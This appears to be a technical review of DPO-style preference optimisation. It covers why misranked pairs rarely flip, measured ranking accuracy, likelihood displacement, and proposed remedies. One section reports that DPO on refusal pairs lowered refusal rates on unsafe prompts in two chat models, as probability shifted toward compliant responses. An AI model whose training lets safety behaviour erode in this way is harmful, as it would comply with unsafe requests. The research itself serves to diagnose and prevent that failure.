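Suppose the reference model favours the alternative by 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens, a lead of 20 nats. With 70% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, perfect training shifts the pair by 8.5 nats, which leaves the target 11.5 nats behind and about one hundred-thousandth as probable as a response that most raters liked less. The target stays behind because the objective keeps the model close to the reference model, not because the optimisation failed. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same raters would justify a shift of 84.7 nats, more than enough to reverse the ranking.

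The formula requires $\alpha$, the true share of raters who prefer one response to the other, which few datasets include. If a dataset has only one label per pair, setting $\alpha$ to 1 makes the ideal shift infinite. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a single rater's choice with a preference everyone shares. Taken literally, a loss built on single labels always rewards a larger shift, so a flexible enough model trained for long enough would flip every misranked pair, including those with a mistaken label, though developers stop training well before that point.

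Some objectives ask for a fixed shift instead. In identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, the loss on a pair is

$$\Big(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets the desired shift. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the shift is 5 nats. A pair that was wrong by 10 nats reaches a loss of exactly zero while it is still wrong by 5, and any further movement towards the right ranking raises the loss. Chen and colleagues note that a perfect ranking under IPO needs a shift large enough to overcome the worst reference error in the dataset, or else a separate shift for each pair.

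Yang and colleagues rederived the flip condition in 2026. In their version, the best model under the RLHF objective ranks a pair correctly only if the reference margin is above $-(r^+ - r^-)/\beta$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the true rewards of the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference equals $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, so the two conditions are equivalent. They call the region where a model's margin is larger than the reference margin but still negative the "undesirable solution space", and argue that models can get stuck there because the gradient shrinks as the margin approaches zero.

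The algebra from Yang and colleagues supports the claim that neither DPO nor RLHF guarantees a correct ranking when the reference model is far enough off. It doesn't support their conclusion that the two methods have different objectives whenever the reference error is too large. The derivation of DPO requires the best model's margin shift to equal the reward difference divided by $\beta$, whatever the reference margin was. The formula from Chen and colleagues holds for both methods without any condition on the reference model, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also ends up with the wrong ranking on these pairs.

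The formula also assumes that the model can set the margin of each pair freely, but real models share their weights across all pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three equally probable responses and a single adjustable parameter, where raising the first response's probability necessarily lowers the second's. With 10 comparisons for each pair of responses, DPO moved the probabilities to 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the average reward rose. When some pairs had more comparisons than others, DPO moved the probabilities to 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, a ranking that contradicts the true rewards, and the average reward fell. Large language models are far less constrained than this toy model, but training them on one kind of pair can still raise or lower the margins of others.

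### Rankings in released models

Chen and colleagues then measured ranking accuracy in open models from 2023 and 2024. They drew 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets and scored the responses by summed and by average log-probability. Most preference-trained models were below 60% accuracy on most datasets. The main exception was a synthetic dataset built with GPT-J, an older open model, where several models exceeded 94% by average score. The results on two other datasets look much worse than they are. One of these, UltraFeedback, has four responses to each prompt, and a model counted as correct only if it put all four in the right order. Random guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time (1 in 24), and the tested models managed 2.1% to 3.5% by average score.

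Their tables include two models both before and after DPO, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters. By average score, they ranked these percentages of pairs correctly:

| Dataset | Tulu 2 before | Tulu 2 after | Zephyr before | Zephyr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set (assistant replies judged by crowdworkers) | 51.8 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set (Reddit answers) | 44.4 | 45.3 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
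| Synthetic GPT-J pairs | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Alpaca Farm (instructions with several raters) | 53.2 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 54.3 |

No change exceeds 1.4 percentage points, and three of the eight are decreases. The two models also changed by less than one point on each of these datasets when measured by summed score. A small net change could hide many flips in both directions, and the models may not have been trained on these datasets. But the table shows no evidence that DPO taught either model to rank responses as people do.

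To see how far these accuracies fall short of what the objective would allow, Chen and colleagues applied their formula for perfect training to Alpaca Farm, which records the votes of four raters. They did not always know which $\beta$ the developers had used, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The last two columns give the lowest, median and highest result, all in percent:

| Model | Actual, by average | Actual, by sum | Idealized, by average | Idealized, by sum |
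|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54 | 42 | 86 / 98 / 100 | 90 / 99 / 100 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53 | 42 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 91 / 99 / 100 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54 | 40 | 73 / 73 / 97 | 67 / 93 / 100 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53 | 40 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 91 / 99 / 100 |

They call the distance between actual and median idealized accuracy the alignment gap, and it ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points.

The actual accuracies are measured directly, but the idealized ones are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the share of dissenters to 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. Four matching votes are weak evidence of 99.9% agreement in the population, and at $\beta = 0.1$ this assumption produces a shift of 69 nats.

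The idealized accuracies by sum are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta = 10$, the formula shifts the log-probability difference by only 0.69 nats for a unanimous pair and 0.11 for a pair with a three-to-one vote. Tulu 2 ranked 41.9% of pairs correctly by sum before DPO. It could reach 91% only if it had misranked about half of all pairs by less than 0.69 nats over the whole response, which is implausible for responses of ordinary length. The idealized accuracies by average apply the full correction to the ratio of geometric means. With 70% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, this shifts the average by 8.47 nats per token, whereas the DPO optimum for 200-token responses would shift it by 0.04. The size of the alignment gap therefore deserves little weight.

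### Counting the flips

The released models show only the state before and after training. To follow individual pairs, Chen and colleagues trained three models themselves: GPT-2, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They fine-tuned each one and then applied DPO on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds per model. They chose the learning rate and batch size by a search, and did the same for $\beta$ on the two smaller models. During training they tracked 1,000 pairs from the training set and sorted them into four groups by whether the reference model ranked the pair correctly and whether the current model did.

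The loss fell steadily on every group of pairs except those whose ranking went from right to wrong. In the Pythia run shown in detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began with the wrong ranking had been corrected when the validation loss was lowest. In most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs, that point came at the end of the first of five passes through the data. Training mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

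By summed score, these models initially rank a little over half of the pairs incorrectly. Correcting fewer than a tenth of those pairs raises the share ranked correctly by at most about 5 percentage points, and pairs that flip from correct to incorrect reduce that gain. The models had trained on these examples, so poor generalisation cannot explain the result.

Chen and colleagues plotted each pair's loss against its reference error and found that the correctly ranked pairs were mostly those the reference model had already ranked correctly. The boundary between correct and incorrect rankings in such a plot follows algebraically from the theorem. In the experiment, few pairs crossed that boundary before the point at which a developer would normally stop training.

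Their examples of pairs that are hard to learn suggest one reason. In the most extreme example, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will look up reviews. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model scores the short reply 457.6 nats higher, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the ranking changed. After training, the loss on this pair was 3.05, above the starting value of 0.693, so the margin had moved the wrong way. The pairs with the next two largest errors had losses of 2.2 and 0.95, so their margins had also moved the wrong way.

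Chen and colleagues observe that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones. Because summed scores are biased by length, length probably explains many of the "wrong" rankings in the experiment, and a model that failed to correct them hasn't necessarily failed to learn the preference. Scoring by average removes much of this effect, but the models' accuracy on HH-RLHF was also close to 50% with average scores.

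Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that only about half of the UltraFeedback training pairs were ranked correctly by average score after DPO. The preferred response had the lower average score in almost half of the pairs where it had the higher DPO reward. Part of this disagreement may come from length, because the reward uses summed scores and subtracts the reference model's score, whereas the ranking uses averages and no reference model. The figures also leave out the ranking before training, so they don't show how many pairs DPO flipped.

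The evidence that flips are rare is limited. Chen and colleagues trained on a single dataset because of the cost, and say that tests on others would be valuable. Their models date from 2019 to 2023. HH-RLHF has one rater per example, so some of its labels must be wrong, and those pairs shouldn't flip. These limits don't affect the flip condition or the loss threshold, but they do affect the share of pairs that flip, which depends on the size of the reference errors, on $\beta$ and on how long training lasts.

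More recent models can have much higher ranking accuracy. For example, the Qwen2.5 models in Li's test scored above 70% on RewardBench. The base model already had most of that accuracy, which fits the earlier pattern, although the tuning in Li's test involved more than a single run of DPO.

### Objectives that aim at the ranking

A loss without a reference model treats every misranked pair as an error, regardless of how the starting model scored it. Under SimPO, a pair has the right ranking by average score exactly when its loss is at most $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$. With a target margin $\gamma$ of 1, this threshold is 1.313 for every pair. The gradient weight depends only on the current margin, so a wrongly ranked pair always gets a larger weight than a correctly ranked one. Under DPO, a wrongly ranked pair can get a smaller weight. In the first table, pair E is wrong by 40 nats and has a weight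 of 0.12, while pair A is right by 17 nats and has a weight of 0.38.

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2026) gives misranked pairs a larger target margin. It starts from SimPO and compares each pair's scaled margin with the mean of the current training batch. A pair at or above the mean gets a target margin of zero, while a pair below it gets a target that grows exponentially with its distance from the mean. Suppose the mean and the standard deviation are both 1 and $\beta$ is 3. A pair with a scaled margin of -1 then gets a target of about 22, which keeps its gradient weight close to the maximum until long after the model has started to rank it correctly. A pair at 1.5 gets a target of zero, and its gradient weight is only 0.18.

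They trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters and Mistral models with 7 billion on UltraFeedback, and report these ranking accuracies on pairs like those in training, in percent:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned from the base model | 69.7 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned from the base model | 64.7 | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82.2 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
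| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.2 | 84.5 | 84.0 |

The methods without a reference model are 8 to 13 points ahead of DPO for the two models fine-tuned from a base model. The gap is much smaller for the Instruct models. A separate reward model built their preference pairs by choosing the best and worst of five responses from the model itself. Two samples from one model may well have closer scores than texts by different authors, which would leave smaller errors to correct.

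These figures have two weaknesses as evidence about flips. First, Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the trained model's likelihoods but treat the sign of each method's internal score as equivalent. For SimPO and AMaPO, that score is a difference of per-token averages, which can disagree with the likelihoods when the responses differ in length. It is also unclear whether Deng and colleagues scored DPO by likelihood or by its reward. Second, the table omits the starting models, so it shows which method ends up with the better ranking but not how many pairs each one corrected.

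On RM-Bench, a test with subtler differences between responses, the advantage nearly disappears. Average accuracy for DPO, SimPO and AMaPO across the four starting models ranged from 53.2% to 58.6%, below the 60% that Chen and colleagues had reported two years earlier. Style explains much of the difficulty. The DPO-trained Mistral base model was right on 89.8% of pairs when the better response also had the better style, but on 18.7% when it had the worse style. AMaPO, which was built to correct misranked pairs, raised the second figure to only 25.4%.

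Yang and colleagues keep the reference model and change the target instead. In the more practical of their two methods, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}} - \Phi)\big), \qquad \Phi = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\big(1 + e^{\tau(\gamma - m_{\mathrm{ref}})}\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest margin the developer will accept and $\tau$ (unrelated to the constant in IPO) controls how smoothly the correction sets in. In effect, the correction $\Phi$ replaces the reference margin as the target by whichever is larger, the reference margin or $\gamma$. Take $\gamma$ and $\tau$ both at 1. For a pair that the reference model has wrong by 10 nats, $\Phi$ is 11 and the new target is a lead of 1 nat. For a pair that is right by 10 nats, $\Phi$ is almost zero and the loss is practically that of DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, the misranked pair starts with a gradient weight of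 0.75 instead of 0.5, and its ranking becomes correct at a loss of 0.744, where DPO would need 0.313.

Their other method adds a correction equal to a constant times $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + 1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$. For a 20-token response at -1.4 nats per token, the reciprocal is about 1.4 trillion, and for one twice as long it is the square of that. A single constant can hardly suit pairs of different lengths unless the probabilities are first normalized by length. Yang and colleagues prove that with a large enough constant the optimal model ranks every training pair correctly, but the flip experiment showed that DPO training can stop far from the optimum.

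*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the ranking to decide when to apply a penalty. It adds a third response to each pair, which the reference model generates by always picking the most probable token. The method penalizes this default response only while the model in training still scores the rejected response above the preferred one. The penalty therefore affects the pair's margin only indirectly.

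*FocalPO* (2025), which responds to the findings of Chen and colleagues, instead concentrates training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. This makes sense if the remaining pairs are mostly mislabelled or too far off to correct, but it widens the margins on correctly ranked pairs rather than raising the preference rate by flipping misranked ones.

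## When training lowers the probability of both responses

Even a loss designed to improve the ranking, such as SimPO's, constrains only the difference between two scores, which can grow while both scores fall. By 2024 several groups had noticed that preferred responses became less probable during DPO training, even as the loss fell and the margin grew. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and defined it as occurring in a dataset when training reduces the loss but lowers the mean log-probability of the preferred responses.

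### What a difference leaves open

If training lowers the target's score and the alternative's score by the same number of nats, the DPO loss stays the same. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that many different models can minimise this loss. If a model minimises it, you can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a given prompt by the same factor, spread the remaining probability over the other possible responses in any way, and the new model will also minimise it.

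An invented case with only three possible responses shows what can go wrong:

| | Before training | After training | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 0.10 | -1.39 |
| Alternative | 0.35 | 0.01 | -3.56 |
| Third response | 0.25 | 0.89 | +1.27 |

The log margin rises from 0.13 to 2.30. The ranking is correct, the pair counts as a success for reward accuracy, and the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.693 to 0.591. The target's share of the two responses' combined probability rises from 53% to 91%. But the model now produces the third response 89% of the time, and it produces the target a quarter as often as before training.

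A model with probabilities of 0.682, 0.068 and 0.25 would have the same margin and the same loss, so nothing computed from the margin can distinguish the two outcomes. The target's score can distinguish them, because it falls by 1.39 nats in the first case and rises by 0.53 in the second. Anyone reporting a margin shift should therefore also report the change in the target's score. This change doesn't show where any lost probability went. In the example it can only have gone to the third response, but a real model can write many other responses, including paraphrases of the target and answers with the opposite meaning.

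### How one update moves both scores

The DPO gradient pushes the target's score up, so it is not obvious why the score should ever fall. The reason is that both responses depend on the same weights. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a single update does. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the target's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change to the weights raises it fastest, and let $g^-$ be the same for the alternative. A DPO step moves the weights along $g^+ - g^-$, and for a small step

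$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size, $\beta$ and the pair's current weight. The inner product $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. In that case, any change that lowers the alternative tends to lower the target too. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Three sets of invented numbers give the three possible outcomes:

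| $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ | Target | Alternative | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | $+3C$ | $-8C$ | $+11C$ |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | $-C$ | $-4C$ | $+3C$ |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | $+4C$ | $+C$ | $+3C$ |

The margin never shrinks, because its change is $C\,\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$. The target's probability falls when the inner product of $g^+$ and $g^-$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$, and the alternative's probability rises when the inner product is larger than $\|g^-\|^2$.

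Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which favours both log-probabilities falling. They saw this when training Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. With Mistral 7B on the same data, both log-probabilities rose overall. That can also be a problem, because a developer trying to stop a model from producing certain unsafe responses may make them more probable. In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues also showed that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens.

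Whether a preferred response gains or loses probability can change during training. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked $\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ in a small Qwen2.5 model. This quantity went from positive to negative, and the preferred responses' log-probability rose slowly and then fell. Other pairs in the dataset also affect the result. When Kim and colleagues applied one update from a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. After one update from a whole dataset, many preferred responses had become less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to responses with related meanings.

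### Similar responses and the CHES score

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require long responses or many examples. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, to be answered in a single token. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred token, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the target's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and some of the tokens that gained most:

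| Model | Training pair | Target's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes"; also "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; also "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes"; also "Yes" after a space |
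| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; also "sure" |

In the fourth row, the target's log-probability fell by 3.5 nats, but the tokens listed as gaining probability are other ways of writing the same answer. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. In their experiments, responses with the opposite meaning gained probability when the target and the alternative were close in meaning.

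Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and takes the inner product of that vector with a fixed vector for each token, the token's unembedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the target's unembedding minus the alternative's, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

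Suppose each unembedding has two components, one for agreement and one for how common the word is. Let "No" be (-1, 1), "Never" (-1.2, -1) and "Yes" (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.2, 2), because their agreement components nearly cancel. A step in this direction raises the logit of "Yes" by 2.2 and that of "No" by 1.8, and lowers that of "Never" by 2.24. Once the probability of "Never" is close to zero, every further step moves probability from "No" to "Yes", while the margin between "No" and "Never" keeps growing.

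For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of a response. These embeddings are summed separately over the target and the alternative. The score is the inner product of the two totals minus the squared length of the target's total. If the target's total is (2, 1) and the alternative's is (3, 2), the score is 8 - 5 = 3. If the alternative's total is (-1, 1) instead, the score is -1 - 5 = -6. A higher score means the responses are more similar and predicts a larger fall in the target's log-probability. The formula has the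 same form as the condition from Yuan and colleagues, with embeddings in place of gradients, but it takes much less compute because it needs only one pass of the model over the data.

The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could set them freely, and it replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, so the score needed an empirical test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained each model separately on each subset. For every model, the preferred responses lost more probability in the subsets with higher scores, and they gained probability in the lowest-scoring subset. Earlier work had suggested that the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other was a warning sign, but it did not predict these losses.

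The score also depends on length. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version to select data.

### The squeezing effect

Displacement also arises from the softmax function itself. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked at what happens when training pushes one token's probability down. The gradient lowers that token's logit, but it also raises the logit of every other token in proportion to the token's current probability. The tokens that were already likely therefore gain on the rest. With logits that can move freely and a step size of 1, pushing down a token that had only 1% of the probability gives:

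| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | -0.99 | 0.002 |

Token A's probability rose by 0.10, far more than the rejected token's entire probability before the update. The rest came from tokens B and C, which the update did not target. If C were the next token of the preferred response, the update would have made that response less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They argue that it is worst when the rejected token is already unlikely, which is common when people or other models wrote the responses.

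*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that squeezing may get stronger as training goes on, because DPO makes the rejected response less and less probable, and squeezing intensifies as that probability falls. But the pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as its margin grows, which works against this strengthening.

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses and of several texts not in the training data, such as paraphrases of each response. Nearly all of these texts became less probable during DPO. The probability of the preferred response's paraphrases fell faster than that of the preferred response, but more slowly than that of the rejected response's paraphrases.

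To find out where the probability had gone, they fed the model the preferred response and recorded the log-probability of the most likely token at each position. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from -113 to -63 over eight epochs. This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. It is weaker evidence about what the model would write, because the model predicted each top token from a prefix of the preferred response, and the top tokens together may not form a coherent text.

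In a toy experiment in *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. The probability of the preferred responses rose at first and then fell, while the probability of the two unseen responses rose. The problem was milder when both the preferred and rejected responses started out probable, as they would if the model had written them.

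These accounts differ on which responses gain probability. According to the squeezing argument, the responses that were already most likely gain. In Razin and colleagues' theory, the gains depend on the direction of the difference between the two responses, so a token with the opposite meaning can gain. Jian and colleagues support the first view with a theorem that the probability goes mainly to the model's most likely output when the preferred response loses probability. In their experiment, they trained a small model on five correct and five incorrect answers to 11 times 12. The most likely output, which was in neither group, gained probability. The correct answers also gained, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which the preferred response loses probability.

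### Training a model to refuse

The most serious example comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were of the same kind. They then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts.

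On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the held-out prompts were similar. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so the drops did not come from trading safety for helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on those pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". The log-probability of the preferred refusals fell, and some of the probability went to responses that complied with the request. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

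Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. DPO on this small set raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. Adding a supervised loss term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

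Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores. In this setting, a developer might get much of the benefit without computing embeddings, by keeping the pairs whose two responses the judge labelled differently. The score would be more useful where no such labels exist, but the experiment doesn't test that. The experiment shows that having the model write its own training responses is not enough to prevent displacement, although the toy experiment by Yan and colleagues might suggest otherwise.

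### When displacement is harmless

DPO has made many models better at following instructions, even though displacement is common. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign. A useful answer can be worded in many ways, so a model can become more likely to give a good answer even as the probability of one particular wording falls.

Some fall in the preferred responses' probability may even be expected. If these responses were typical samples from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability would equal minus the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, so it could not be positive. This is roughly the case after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that used an argument of this kind to conclude that DPO inevitably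 lowers the preferred response's probability, which is too strong because preferred responses need not be typical samples. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, preferred responses gained probability when the CHES scores were low, and also when the responses to unsafe prompts came from a varied set of models with labels from human raters.

A large fall in a response's log-probability can also come from very few tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined the change in each token's log-probability after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes lay between -2.5 and +2.5 nats, but the worst token in a response had typically lost about 10. Suppose one token in a 200-token response loses 10 nats and each of the others gains 0.02. The response's log-probability falls by about 6 nats, even though every other token has become slightly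 more likely. Im and colleagues suggest that this is why the quality of generated text can improve while the preferred responses become less probable.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) go further in *Differential Information*, arguing that displacement is part of how models learn to follow instructions. On their account, people judge responses to instructions by many criteria at once, and learning those preferences spreads probability over a wider range of texts. The preferred responses often start near the peaks of the model's distribution, so they lose some probability.

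To test this, they built a variant called DPO-PG that adjusts each update so that the preferred response gains while the rejected one falls or stays level. They compared it with DPO on a Mistral 7B model, using four values of $\beta$ for DPO:

| Training data | Method | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | WildBench rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro | DPO | 18.5 to 23.4 | 1141.7 to 1146.9 |
| Magpie-Pro | DPO-PG | 19.6 | 1130.1 |
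| Magpie-G27 | DPO | 25.4 to 30.0 | 1136.9 to 1148.7 |
| Magpie-G27 | DPO-PG | 24.0 | 1130.1 |

Arena-Hard and WildBench test open-ended instructions. DPO-PG did worse than DPO on both, except that one DPO setting on Magpie-Pro had a lower Arena-Hard win rate than DPO-PG. DPO-PG did better on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These results support the practical claim that preventing displacement helps performance on some tasks and hurts it on others. They support the explanation less strongly, because DPO-PG also changes the training in other ways, and Won and colleagues regard at least one of their estimates of how widely the probability spreads as a possible outlier.

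### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised term to the DPO loss, so that training also rewards the preferred response's own log-probability. DPOP, a method from 2024, is more selective and adds a penalty only when the preferred response falls below its probability under the reference model. The method from Im and colleagues, N-DPO, instead holds the combined probability of the two responses near its starting value. Its penalty is

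$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)^2$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In the three-response example, treating each response as one token, the pair's combined probability fell from 0.75 to 0.11, which gives a penalty of $3.68\lambda$. The other outcome with the same margin, 0.682 and 0.068, keeps the total at 0.75 and has no penalty. So N-DPO distinguishes two outcomes that DPO treats as equal, and it still lets probability move from the alternative to the target.

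Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback with each method. The first figure in each cell is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The figure in brackets is the change in the average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, in points:

| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
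| DPO | 23.66 (-2.80) | 21.72 (-3.25) | 8.96 (-1.58) |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.11 (+3.88) | 4.12 (+0.53) | 2.69 (-4.89) |
| DPOP | 18.22 (+0.81) | 15.92 (+1.38) | 4.42 (+1.28) |
| N-DPO | 25.48 (-0.98) | 24.97 (+3.04) | 9.88 (+0.72) |

Both methods that keep the preferred response's probability from falling had lower win rates than DPO on all three models, but they did better on the benchmarks in five of six cases. Won and colleagues found something similar with DPO-PG. N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for every model. The supervised term's win rate on Llama was very low, far below the starting model's, but this may be due more to poorly chosen settings than to a flaw in the idea. Applying the same penalty to SimPO lowered the win rate slightly on two models. On OLMo it raised the win rate but left the benchmark average 4.81 points below the starting model's.

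Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO. That penalty is supposed to cover every possible response, but they prove that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. Under the narrower penalty, the best model gives each response in the data at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high. The bound is $1/e$ because the KL divergence is defined by the function $t \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old, and this function is lowest at $t = 1/e$.

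They therefore replaced it with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where the probability hasn't changed. The resulting method, SquaredPO, amounts to DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response that doubles when the response's probability halves. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries and had GPT-4 compare its output with that of the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
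|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO mostly protected the model from the damage of long training but did not improve the summaries much. SquaredPO and DPO also scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 after one epoch. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition on the function is necessary for preventing displacement, but they did not prove that it is sufficient.

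To counter this, Ren and Sutherland ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would be less improbable when DPO began pushing them down. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, with a win rate of 47% against the usual procedure, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* addresses the same effect by changing the optimiser, on the theory that lowering the probability of responses makes errors grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply.

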